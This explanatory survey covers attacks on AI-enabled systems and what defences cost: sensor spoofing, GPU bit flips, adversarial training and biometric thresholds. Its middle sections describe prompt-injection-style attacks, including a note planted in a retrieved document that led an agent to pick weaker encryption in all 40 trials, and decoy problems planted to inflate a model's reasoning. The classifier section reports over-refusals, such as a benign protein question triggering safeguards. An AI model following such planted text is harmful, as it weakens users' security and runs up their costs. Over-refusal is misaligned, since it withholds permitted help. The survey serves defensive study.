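The researchers' defence compares the motion calculated from the LiDAR with the motion measured by inertial sensors and wheels. If the two disagree too much, the robot discards the LiDAR position and relies on the other sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, this detected 97 percent of the errors, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct. A smaller share of alarms would be correct for a robot that attackers rarely target. While the robot runs without LiDAR, its position errors build up, as they did in KILVO's tests. LiDARs that vary the timing of their pulses are harder to deceive.

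The harm from such an attack depends on how the system combines its sensors. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, describes how false LiDAR data can lead to a collision in systems where LiDAR dominates the combined result. The detectors that scored zero without LiDAR in Zhang and colleagues' tests would be obvious targets. Cameras are even easier to disable, with a bright light or a piece of tape, and the images they record can also slow a model down.

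### Inputs that make a model compute longer

Some attacks leave the answer correct but make it late or expensive. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes two aims. A malicious user may want to overload a shared service, or someone may plant text in a document or web page so that an innocent user's agent runs up a large bill processing it.

In 2021, Hong and colleagues attacked early-exit networks, which save time only when they can stop at an early layer. Attackers can slow reasoning models much more, because the length of their reasoning can vary enormously. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that hid decoy problems in public content. Models that read the content used up to 46 times as much reasoning and still answered correctly, so a monitor that checks only the answers would miss the attack. Another attack made a service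 take more than 250 times as long to respond.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found that text seen through a robot's camera can slow its vision-language model if the text seems to demand difficult reasoning, though most text in a scene does not do so reliably. If a half-second reply takes seven times as long, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 3.5 metres before receiving it.

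Developers can limit the time and number of tokens for each reply, and plan a safe action for when a reply exceeds them. Limits for each user also protect a shared service. But if a robot switches to a smaller model whenever the large one is late, an attacker can decide which model is in control by causing delays. The planned action should be something like slowing down, unless the small model has passed its own tests for the task.

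### Forcing a weaker mode

A downgrade attack makes a system use a weaker option when a stronger one is available. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) tested this on an AI agent setting up encrypted connections. The researchers planted a note in a document the agent retrieved. The note claimed that a newer form of encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers, failed with older software, and it recommended an older setting until someone fixed the problem. With no defence in place, an agent running GPT-5.1 chose the weaker encryption in all 40 trials.

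The note never mentioned security or told the agent to ignore its instructions, so a filter for suspicious commands would probably let it through. A sturdier defence is to have ordinary software reject any setting below a fixed minimum, whatever the agent has read. Old devices that need the weaker setting would then lose their connection until a person approved an exception.

A satellite may need a fallback mode without encryption, because if its encryption module breaks, it cannot read the encrypted commands that might rescue it. *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing remedies. The satellite can turn off encryption after a long period without a valid command, but this may leave it out of control for too long. Alternatively, it can accept an unencrypted emergency command at any time, but an attacker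 who learns that command can then switch off the satellite's protection.

One proposal adds a delay, M, between the emergency command and the switch it triggers. The satellite reports that it has received the command, and the control centre cancels the switch if it never sent one. A longer delay gives the centre more time to react to a forged command, but a satellite with a real fault must wait longer to switch.

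Huang and colleagues assume that forging messages to a satellite is fairly easy and that blocking genuine ones throughout the delay is much harder. The second assumption may be wrong for a robot on a building's wireless network, because a nearby attacker could jam the cancellation, and the robot would then switch when the delay ended. A robot that people can reach should stay locked until someone repairs it in person.

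### Inducing memory errors

Rowhammer is an attack in which a program reads some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it works on the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. The attacker's program has to run on the same processor as the victim's, which can happen when cloud customers share one.

A single flipped bit cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71 percent to under 0.1 percent. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were enough to cause nearly as large a drop. The damaging flips were in the highest exponent bit of a weight, while flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

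Error-correcting memory stopped this attack, but many owners leave it off because it slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud companies that rented out these processors with error correction off by default. The paper also showed how an attacker could use flipped bits to take control of the whole computer.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then defeated error correction itself. Their method caused 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, enough that two or three sometimes fell within the same protected block. With error correction on, one processor suffered an error it could detect but not repair about once an hour. Each one stopped every program until a reset, which takes about 0.3 hours in a cloud data centre. At 23.5 errors per 24 hours of running, the processor runs for 1.02 hours between errors, so the share of time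 lost is

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) = 22.7%

The processor also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting such an error. On computers that did not restrict the processor's access to main memory, the researchers could take control in that time. A check that stops a system has to act before any program uses the bad data.

Nvidia advises owners to keep error correction on but not to rely on it alone, according to OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers. It also recommends restricting the processor's access to main memory, watching for unusual numbers of errors and resets, and reviewing who shares each machine. The researchers found no bit flips on the newer models they tested or on those with other types of memory. A robot that runs only its maker's software is much less exposed, because the attacker first has to get a program onto it.

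### No extra authority in a weaker mode

A weaker mode should never allow an action that the normal mode forbids. Otherwise, an attacker can gain permission by breaking a sensor. This rule is not enough, because the car in the first example was allowed to do the same thing in both modes, and the attacker's chances still rose tenfold. The weaker mode must also drop any action that depended on the lost check, or replace the check with one that is about as hard to fool. For example, if a lock accepts a passcode when its camera fails, an attacker who disables the camera needs only the passcode.

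Emergencies, however, seem to require giving a system more freedom during a failure. Waymo now lets its cars pass dark traffic signals without asking for help when the company has marked the area as blacked out. This is defensible because the permission comes from Waymo's decision about the area, so a car cannot get it just by losing its connection. The message that marks the area therefore needs strong protection against forgery.

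### Repeated mode changes as a warning

Suppose a robot accidentally loses its radar once in 100 hours on average, and the losses are independent. Three or more losses in the same hour would happen by accident about once in 6 million hours. If attackers strike in one hour out of a million and always cause at least three losses, there is about an 86 percent chance that an hour with three or more losses is due to an attack.

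The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a loose cable causes repeated losses in one hour out of 10,000, the probability of an attack falls to about 1 percent. Other innocent causes can look even more like an attack. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an hour in January 2026 when ships near Los Angeles lost GPS or reported impossible positions, and one large container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots. Local officials concluded that a GPS test was the likely cause.

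If its mode changes several times in an hour, the robot can stay in the more restricted mode, save its records and ask a person to inspect it. This response is right for both an attack and a fault such as a loose cable, so the robot does not need to determine which one occurred. The count should include small changes as well as large ones. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) shows that an attacker can recover a complete encryption key through a series of partial downgrades, even if one of the two devices accepts only full-length keys.

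### Checking sensors against each other

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) recommends comparing sensors because an attacker must then deceive several at once, in a consistent way. But the comparison is useful only if sensors rarely disagree in normal operation. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to make a LiDAR detect objects that the camera could not see. Ordinary reflective surfaces may do the same, so a car that treats every disagreement as an attack will often be wrong, though it can miss a real attack if it ignores them.

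Better filtering reduces the number of sensor disagreements that no attack caused. *MirrorGuard* (2026), for example, is software that removes the false points mirrors create. When a disagreement remains, the car should not automatically trust the sensor it normally prefers, since the attacker may have chosen that one. It can slow down while it collects more evidence. The backup sensors should also stop accepting corrections from a suspect source, or they will copy its errors as the aircraft's inertial system does.

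### Failing closed without shutting down

If a safety check cannot run, the system should block the dangerous actions that depend on it. Otherwise, an attacker can get past the check by disabling it. But a system that fails closed in this way is also easy for an attacker to stop, as in the case of the graphics processor that lost 22.7 percent of its time.

Blocking fewer actions reduces the damage:

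Share of work lost = share of time the check is down × share of work that is blocked

Suppose an attacker disables a kitchen robot's hand-detection camera half the time. If the robot stops all work whenever the camera is out, it loses 50 percent of its work. If only a tenth of its tasks involve knives or hot liquids and it blocks just those, it loses 5 percent. The developer has to establish beforehand that the other tasks are safe without the camera. Nvidia's newer server processors handle memory errors in a similar way, stopping the affected program and leaving the others running, although this does not help with errors that the memory fails to detect.

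Failing closed, or blocking dangerous actions when a safety check can't run, works less well when nearly everything a system does is dangerous. A driverless car can't block dangerous actions and carry on, because driving is itself dangerous. It can slow down, or run the check with a spare sensor of a different type, but an attacker who only wants to stop the car can block that sensor too. Stopping isn't always safe either, as when stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance and firefighters. Failing closed limits what an attacker can make the car do, but keeping the car in service also requires people who can find and remove the source of the interference.

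## What protection costs in computing power and ease of use

Every defence against attackers uses processor time, lowers accuracy on normal inputs or makes the system more tedious to use. Error-correcting memory is one of the less demanding defences, but others multiply the computation by thousands. Developers therefore have to decide how much protection to include, and a phone or small robot can support less than a data centre.

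### Adversarial training

Attackers can often make a model misread an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training prepares a model by training it on such images. For each image x with the correct answer y, the software searches for the change δ that does the most harm, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

Minimise the average of [ max loss(x + δ, y), over all δ no larger than ε ]

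The limit ε is often 4/255, which lets each colour value move by 4 of its 255 steps.

Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training therefore takes about four times as much computation with a three-step search, and about eleven times as much with a ten-step search.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used a three-step search on LLaVA, an open vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. Their strongest attack could move each colour value by up to 8 steps. These are average scores on four tests of questions about pictures:

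| Version of the model | Normal images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image encoder | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary encoder, then adversarial training | 36.5% | 0% |
| Encoder pretrained on attacked images | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, then adversarial training | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The encoder turns a picture into numbers for the language model. When the encoder was fragile, adversarial training of the rest of the model worsened normal results and gave no protection. With a robust encoder, full adversarial training lowered scores on normal images by about 5 points. That figure doesn't account for training the encoder itself, which another team had already done on a web-sized collection of attacked images.

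Protection lowers performance more on some tasks than on others. A method that needs less computing power, which retrains an existing encoder on attacked images, lowered scores by 4 points on general-knowledge questions but by 12 points on questions that require reading text in a picture. The larger drop would probably matter for a robot that reads medicine labels.

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

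Researchers disagree about whether robust models must be less accurate. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Tsipras and colleagues showed that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict for some kinds of data, and Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to patterns that predict the answer well but are easy to disturb.

Suppose an animal's outline identifies it 90 percent of the time and is hard to alter, while faint textures identify it 99 percent of the time but are reversed by a tiny change to the image. A model that relies on the textures scores 99 percent on normal images but almost nothing under attack, whereas one using only the outline scores 90 percent in both cases. If these are the only clues, no training method can reach 99 percent in both.

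The opposing argument is that ordinary photographs are not like this. If images of different classes always differ by more than twice the attacker's limit, there must be a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that several standard image collections meet this condition, which would mean that the trade-off comes from training methods and limited data. Later results give this view some support. Additional unlabelled data reduces the loss, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a milder trade-off than earlier training methods, and Malik and colleagues' robust encoder lost less than 3 points by itself.

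Both sides can be right because they describe different data. Much of the loss on clear photographs is probably avoidable, but fog makes the classes look more alike. At a visibility of 20 metres, black and white surfaces 20 metres away differ by about 5 grey levels. An attacker who can shift each surface by 4 levels can make them look identical, so no training method can produce a model that both tells them apart and resists the attack.

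Adversarial training also protects mainly against the attacks it simulates. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to withstand swapped words may still fail on paraphrases, and that defending against one kind of attack sometimes makes another kind easier.

Developers can also make a model more robust by giving it more computation for each reply. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that this helps considerably against attacked images if training has prepared the model to use the extra computation. The developer trains the model once, but whoever runs it must supply the extra computation for every reply.

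Adding random noise to each image takes even less computing power. In Malik and colleagues' tests, it raised the ordinary model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, and lowered its scores on normal images only slightly. It worked even when the attacker expected noise, but not when the attacker knew the whole defence and adapted to it.

### Randomized smoothing

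Randomized smoothing turns added noise into a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the model gives that answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a more general formula from Cohen and colleagues, R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the share of the second most common answer. In the worst case, all the remaining copies give the same answer, so q = 1 − p. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the general formula then reduces to the simple one.

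With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R, the largest change the guarantee covers, is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1, which gives √3 = 1.73 and exceeds the guarantee. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 1.16 alters each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps. A sticker on a road sign changes the image by far more than the guarantee covers. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

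More noise does not necessarily give a larger guarantee. Doubling σ to 1 would double R if p stayed the same, but the noise also makes the object harder to recognize, which can lower p. If p falls to 0.88, R is 1.17, almost the same as before, and accuracy on normal images may be lower.

The guarantee is expensive because nobody knows p exactly. Even if all n runs give the same answer, the software can be 99.9 percent confident only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n):

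| Runs, all with the same answer | Lowest plausible p | Guaranteed R with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that randomized smoothing typically takes tens of thousands of model runs per input. A small computer that runs its model 20 times a second would need more than eight minutes for 10,000 runs, during which a car at 25 m/s would travel 12.5 kilometres. The paper's faster method cuts the computation nearly tenfold, which would still leave about 50 seconds per image.

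*RRISE* (2026) describes other methods that save time by running the model fewer times on easy inputs, though they still need repeated runs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a certificate that takes less computation, but its guarantee holds on average over many inputs, not for each one. A robot's developer could still use full smoothing in a data centre before release, but the guarantees would apply only to the images tested there.

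### Safety classifiers

Companies that offer language models often add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and replies. Their price has fallen quickly.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical weapons. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the reply as the model wrote it. Together they increased computation by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, tuned for security above all, refused about 44 percent of traffic.

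A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three successors:

| System | Computation, compared with the 2025 design | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and reply (2025 design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
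| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The computation figures are relative to the computation the old classifiers used, not the language model's. If the old system still added about 24 percent to the model's computation, the newest one would add a little under 1 percent. This estimate is rough because the models and software changed between the two papers.

The last drop, from 27.8 to 3.5 percent, came mainly from replacing the small first classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads numbers the language model has already computed while writing its reply. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's computation at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier that needs more computation, in the same kind of cascade that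 saves computation in image recognition. A phone that runs an open model could run such a probe too, although someone would have to train it for that model.

Wrong refusals have fallen much less than computation has. The first paper's figure of 0.38 percentage points was imprecise because it represented only about 19 of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their version of the old design refused 0.073 percent of requests. The newest system refuses 0.050 percent, or 1 in 2,000, and some of those refusals are correct.

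A classifier that uses little computing power can still be strict. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The company said it had tuned them conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions. (A session can contain many requests, so this rate is not comparable with the 0.05 percent.) *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the model answered it normally soon afterwards.

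Customers also pay directly for some false alarms. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its classifiers blocked before the model had written anything, but only in biology and two other categories. The charges were meant to discourage coordinated attacks, and Anthropic chose the categories with the fewest false alarms.

### Encryption and protected execution

Many phone and laptop processors have special instructions for AES, the most widely used encryption standard. A door sensor or medical implant without them has to run AES as ordinary software, which takes more time and battery power. NIST's *Lightweight Cryptography* says the agency began studying the problem in 2013 and looked for methods for devices on which its existing standards performed unacceptably.

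The resulting standard, which NIST (2025) released in August of that year, contains four algorithms from a family called Ascon. They need less computing power and time than conventional methods:

- Ascon-AEAD128 encrypts data and detects tampering. A camera could use it to stop an attacker from replacing frames on their way to the processor.
- Ascon-Hash256 computes a short fingerprint of a file, so that a device can check a software update or a model's weights.
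- Two variants let the developer choose the length of the fingerprint. A shorter one saves energy, and one variant also adds a label that keeps the fingerprints of different devices apart.

A cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights can reveal deliberate tampering as well as the accidental memory errors that simple checksums catch. An attacker who alters the weights can usually adjust them until a simple checksum matches again, but cannot feasibly make them match the fingerprint. The device has to keep the correct fingerprint where the attacker cannot replace it.

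Small devices can also leak secrets through their power use or timing. NIST says Ascon is easier to protect against such leaks than many traditional algorithms, though no algorithm is immune. Ascon's encryption works only between devices that already share a key. Agreeing on a key with an unfamiliar device requires other methods, which usually need more computation.

Protected execution depends more on the hardware. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that the main operating system cannot read or alter, so malicious software on a phone cannot steal a stored fingerprint or fake a successful match. A device without one can use a separate security chip or, on some processors, an isolated virtual machine. Software alone cannot provide the same protection, so a device with none of these should have fewer permissions.

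### How one threshold trades security for convenience

Stricter face recognition on a phone protects it better against strangers but makes it harder for the owner to unlock. The software scores how closely a new image matches the owner's stored face and unlocks the phone if the score exceeds a threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts by strangers that succeed, and the false rejection rate is the share of attempts by the owner that fail. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

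In an invented example, strangers' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the owner's scores follow one centred on 6 in good light and 4.5 in poor light. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1:

| Light | Threshold | Strangers accepted | Owner rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.1 | 1 in 50,000 | 3% |
| Poor | 4.1 | 1 in 50,000 | 35% |
| Poor | 2.6 | 1 in 220 | 3% |

In poor light, the developer can either keep the threshold and annoy the owner with more rejections, or lower it and admit about 230 times as many strangers. If an app lowers its threshold in the dark without telling the owner, a thief can trigger the change by switching off the lamp.

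### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) examines how 11 Thai clinics used Google software in 2018 and 2019 to check photographs for diabetic eye disease. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken, and poor lighting spoiled some of the photographs. In the first six months, the software rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

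Rejecting a bad photograph is sensible, because a guess could miss a disease that causes blindness. But the original procedure referred anyone with a rejected image to a specialist, which could mean a long journey and lost wages, and nurses were frustrated when they could see nothing wrong. The researchers later changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether to refer the patient.

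In a larger trial at nine Thai clinics, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, the system detected 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 percent for the specialists who reviewed the images. But running it also required people to deal with the images it rejected.

### Infrared light and Windows Hello

Better sensors can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections. An infrared camera with its own lamp records a face in a dark room, so the owner's match scores stay high and the threshold doesn't have to be lowered. Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, worked this way for years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft has broken Windows Hello facial recognition*.

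In April 2025, a Microsoft security fix stopped Windows Hello facial recognition from working in the dark. Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark* reports that the update required the colour camera to detect a visible face as well, and links the change to a weakness that allowed spoofing. An attacker now has to fool both the infrared and colour cameras, but facial sign-in fails if either one cannot detect a face. Users in dark rooms had to type PINs or passwords instead, according to BetaNews' *Windows Hello Facial Recognition Fails in the Dark After Update*.

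### How Android grades its sensors

The false acceptance rate measures how often a sensor accepts a random stranger, so it does not cover someone holding the owner's photograph. Google therefore added the spoof acceptance rate, which measures how often a sensor accepts a copy such as a printed photo or a mask (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

Android's current rules require every class of face or fingerprint sensor to accept fewer than 1 in 50,000 strangers, and strongly recommend that it reject the owner less than 10 percent of the time. The classes differ in how well they resist copies and in what they may unlock:

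| Class | Copies accepted, at most | Passcode required | What it may unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | 7% | Every 72 hours | Screen, apps and encryption keys |
| 2 | 20% | Every 24 hours | Screen and apps |
| 1 | 30% | Every 24 hours | Screen only |

Phones with Class 1 or 2 sensors must ask for the passcode or a Class 3 scan after four idle hours or three failed attempts. For Classes 2 and 3, the phone must run the matching in a protected environment, so a cheap phone without one can still offer face recognition, but only to unlock the screen.

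A good copy is much more likely than a stranger to get past a sensor. If attempts were independent, three tries with a good copy would get past a Class 3 sensor at its class limit 20 percent of the time and a Class 1 sensor 66 percent of the time. These figures are probably too high for three tries with the same copy, because a copy that fails once will often fail again.

Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* tells testers to vary the lighting and try smudging the lens, then attack under the conditions that work best for the copy of the owner's biometric. Attempts do not count if the phone gets too little data. A good result therefore shows that poor light does not help an attacker much, but not whether the owner can unlock the phone.

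Testing also takes time. Android recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which takes about 32 hours of attempts with ten people. With that margin, a sensor measured at 7 percent may have a true rate as high as 12 percent. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 800 hours.

### The passcode sets the real strength

When a face does not match, the phone asks for a passcode, and an attacker can force this by covering the camera. A stranger's face unlocks the phone 1 time in 50,000. Five guesses at a random four-digit code, which has 10,000 possibilities, succeed 1 time in 2,000, so the passcode is 25 times as likely to let the stranger in.

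A better face sensor barely changes the total. Suppose a thief tries one face and five codes:

| Face sensor accepts | Code | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 4 digits | About 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 digits | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 6 digits | About 1 in 40,000 |

Adding two digits to a code improves security about twentyfold, and the longer code takes the owner perhaps a second more to enter each time. Real codes are less secure than this because many people choose birthdays or 1234.

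Android's *Biometrics* ranks PINs, patterns and passwords above every sensor. This ranking makes sense against an attacker who has a good photograph of the owner, since even a Class 3 sensor may accept 7 percent of copies and a photograph doesn't reveal the code. It makes less sense against someone who has watched the owner type. The owner needs both a strong code and a strong sensor, because the attacker can choose which one to try.

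### One standard or matched permissions

A company whose product runs on old and new devices can set one minimum standard for all of them or match each device's permissions to its protection. For example, in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 delivery robots, 300 have no protected execution, and only medicine deliveries, which are 5 percent of the work, need it.

| Policy | Work the older robots must give up | Who pays |
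|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum for all | 30% of the fleet's work | The owner, who must replace 300 robots |
| Lenient minimum for all | None | Patients, who bear the risk of theft or tampering |
| Matched permissions | 1.5% of the fleet's work | The developer, who must test and maintain two sets of rules |

A strict minimum for device protection is the easiest to explain and test, but when customers use their own devices, it shuts out people who cannot afford a newer phone. A lenient minimum keeps everyone connected, but it also exposes owners of better devices if the service never uses the extra protection those devices offer.

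When permissions are matched to what each device can do securely, people with weaker devices lose particular functions instead of the whole service. For example, Biometric Update reported in 2023 that face recognition on Google's Pixel 8 Pro was secure enough to approve payments, while Pixel 7 owners had to authenticate again even after a face unlock. They need this extra step most often at night or in the cold, when sensors fail and typing is awkward.

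Matching permissions to a device's protection also gives attackers a reason to lie about that protection. The service therefore needs proof, usually a message signed with a key that the manufacturer stored in a secure chip on the device. A device without such a chip cannot prove its protection and should start with the fewest permissions.

Android combines the two policies. Every class of biometric sensor must meet the same limit on how often it accepts a stranger, and every class requires a passcode as well. Sensors that better resist copies of the owner's fingerprint or face get more permissions. This is probably also the best model for mixed fleets of robots. The common minimum should cover any function whose failure could injure someone, such as detecting people nearby, because bystanders can't choose which robot they encounter.

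## Testing combinations of failures, and what regulation requires

A developer who plans a reduced mode for each failure has to check that every mode works, including when two things fail together. Suppose a robot has eight components, such as cameras, motors and a network link, and each can be working, degraded or missing. That makes 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations. Normal operation plus all single and double failures is a much shorter list:

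1 + 8 × 2 + 28 × 2 × 2 = 129

Eight components form 28 pairs, and each component in a pair can be degraded or missing, which gives 112 configurations. Triple failures would add another 448.

Each configuration has to be run many times. If a robot completes n runs without an accident, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 percent takes about 300 accident-free runs per configuration. At one minute per run, 129 configurations take 27 days of continuous testing, and 6,561 take 3.7 years.

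Stopping at double failures is reasonable if failures are rare and independent. If each component is impaired 1 percent of the time, three or more are impaired together for about half an hour a year. But a shared cause can impair several components at once. A hot day, for example, can slow the processor and add noise to every camera. Developers should add any combination that a shared cause can produce to the 129, however many components it involves.

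### Fault injection and pairwise testing

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and observing the response. A tester can cover a lens, unplug a cable or heat a chip, or use software to drop, delay or freeze camera frames. Software faults are easier to repeat exactly, but they can bypass the part that would fail in practice. For example, deleting frames from a recording only removes images, whereas a loose cable may also crash the camera's driver and block other devices on the same connection.

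Pairwise testing reduces the number of runs by checking many pairs of states in each run. Eight components with three states each have 28 × 9 = 252 pairs of states, such as "camera degraded, network missing". Each run covers 28 of them, and 15 well-chosen runs can cover all 252. The method works well for software settings because many bugs appear whenever two particular settings are combined, whatever the other settings are.

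It works less well for failures. If the three states appear equally often, more than five of the eight components are impaired in a typical run. The robot will probably stop at once, and the tester then learns nothing about how it copes with two failures. Limiting each run to two impaired components solves this, but the method then no longer reduces the number of runs, because covering every pair of failures takes 112.

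Both methods also miss faults that nobody listed, and can miss effects of timing. A robot that loses its camera while holding a full cup faces a different problem from one that starts up without a camera. The order of two failures may also matter, and testing both orders would double the 112 double failures to 224.

### When two sources fail together

Double failures need their own tests because a working component can hide the effect of a broken one. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tested four small open vision-language models on 2,000 questions about photographs, along with retrieved documents. With a clear photograph and a correct document, the models' accuracy was 92.5 to 94.2 percent. Under stress, it averaged 41.3 to 59.9 percent. That average gives equal weight to misleading documents, poor images and documents that contradict the image, so it does not measure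 accuracy when these problems occur together.

For the combined test, the researchers blurred the image heavily and added 20 misleading documents to the correct one:

| Model | No stress | Blur only | Misleading documents only | Extra loss when combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 93% | 97% | 49% | 43 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94% | 97% | 37% | 33 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 94% | 95% | 28% | 24 points |
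| LLaVA-0.5B | 93% | 95% | 20% | 17 points |

The last column shows the loss beyond the sum of the two separate effects. For InternVL3, blur alone raised accuracy by 4 points and misleading documents alone lowered it by 44, which sums to a loss of 40. Together they lowered accuracy by about 83 points, leaving it at about 10 percent. The same calculation gives 5 to 7 percent for the other models, close to the 1 in 21 chance of picking the correct document at random.

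Blur alone seemed harmless because the correct document contained the answer. When the documents disagreed, the models needed the image to choose between them. A developer who tested only blur would have missed this and concluded that the systems barely depend on the camera.

A defence that works against one fault can also make another worse. Basavaraj and Chandel asked models each question with and without the documents, and used the image-only answer whenever the two differed. This raised accuracy by 24 to 48 points when there were 20 misleading documents, but lowered it by 47 to 53 points when the document was correct and the image was heavily blurred. Having the models abstain when the answers differed was safer in both cases, but with misleading documents they then answered only 28 to 53 percent of the questions.

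The four models are small, and three of them ran with 4-bit weights. The accuracy of a newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also fell when the document contradicted the image, from 96.8 to 60.2 percent on 500 of the questions. The researchers did not test it with blur.

### Missing and noisy inputs

Kurosawa's earthquake detectors coped better with lost channels than with noisy ones, and driving systems show a similar pattern. Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, tested five models that label every pixel of a simulated street scene. The models combine colour images, depth images, LiDAR and data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The score, called mean intersection over union, is the area that both the model and the correct labels mark as a given type of object, divided by the area that either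 marks as that type, averaged across all types and scaled from 0 to 100.

| Model | All sensors working | Average over 15 sets of working sensors | Light noise in all sensors | Heavy noise in all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 37.9 | 35.2 | 2.3 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 37.1 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| MAGIC | 66.1 | 45.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 44.9 | 33.1 | 8.7 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 42.0 | 24.9 | 9.3 |

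CMNeXt and GeminiFusion look equally robust to missing sensors, but light noise almost disables GeminiFusion. Liao and colleagues suspect this is because GeminiFusion exchanges so much information between sensors that noise in one spreads to the others.

The combinations are more informative than the averages. CMNeXt scored 51.0 without colour images, 22.9 without depth images and 3.2 without either. Liao and colleagues conclude that it relies too much on colour, but losing depth lowered its score by nearly three times as much. The LiDAR and the event camera added almost nothing when the other two sensors worked and could not make up for their loss when both failed, so a specification that lists four sensors would give a false impression of redundancy.

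Averaging over likely failures can hide severe drops in performance. If each sensor fails independently 5 percent of the time, CMNeXt's expected score is 63.4, only 3 points below its score with every sensor working. But in the 5 percent of cases where depth images are missing, it scores 23 or less.

Reporting the worst case avoids that problem. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested models that predict quantities such as air pollution or road traffic from past sensor readings. They injected eight faults: drift, weakened signals, noise, spikes, stretched time, compressed time, stuck readings and missing data. For each fault they calculated

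Degradation = average squared error with the fault / average squared error without it

and reported the highest of the eight results.

This ratio should be read alongside the actual errors. On the traffic data, a crude method that repeats the previous day's readings had a worst-case degradation of only 1.21, but its error without any fault was 2.8 times that of PatchTST, the most accurate model. Only Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, degraded more than PatchTST. Choosing a model by its accuracy on clean data can therefore mean choosing one that degrades badly under faults.

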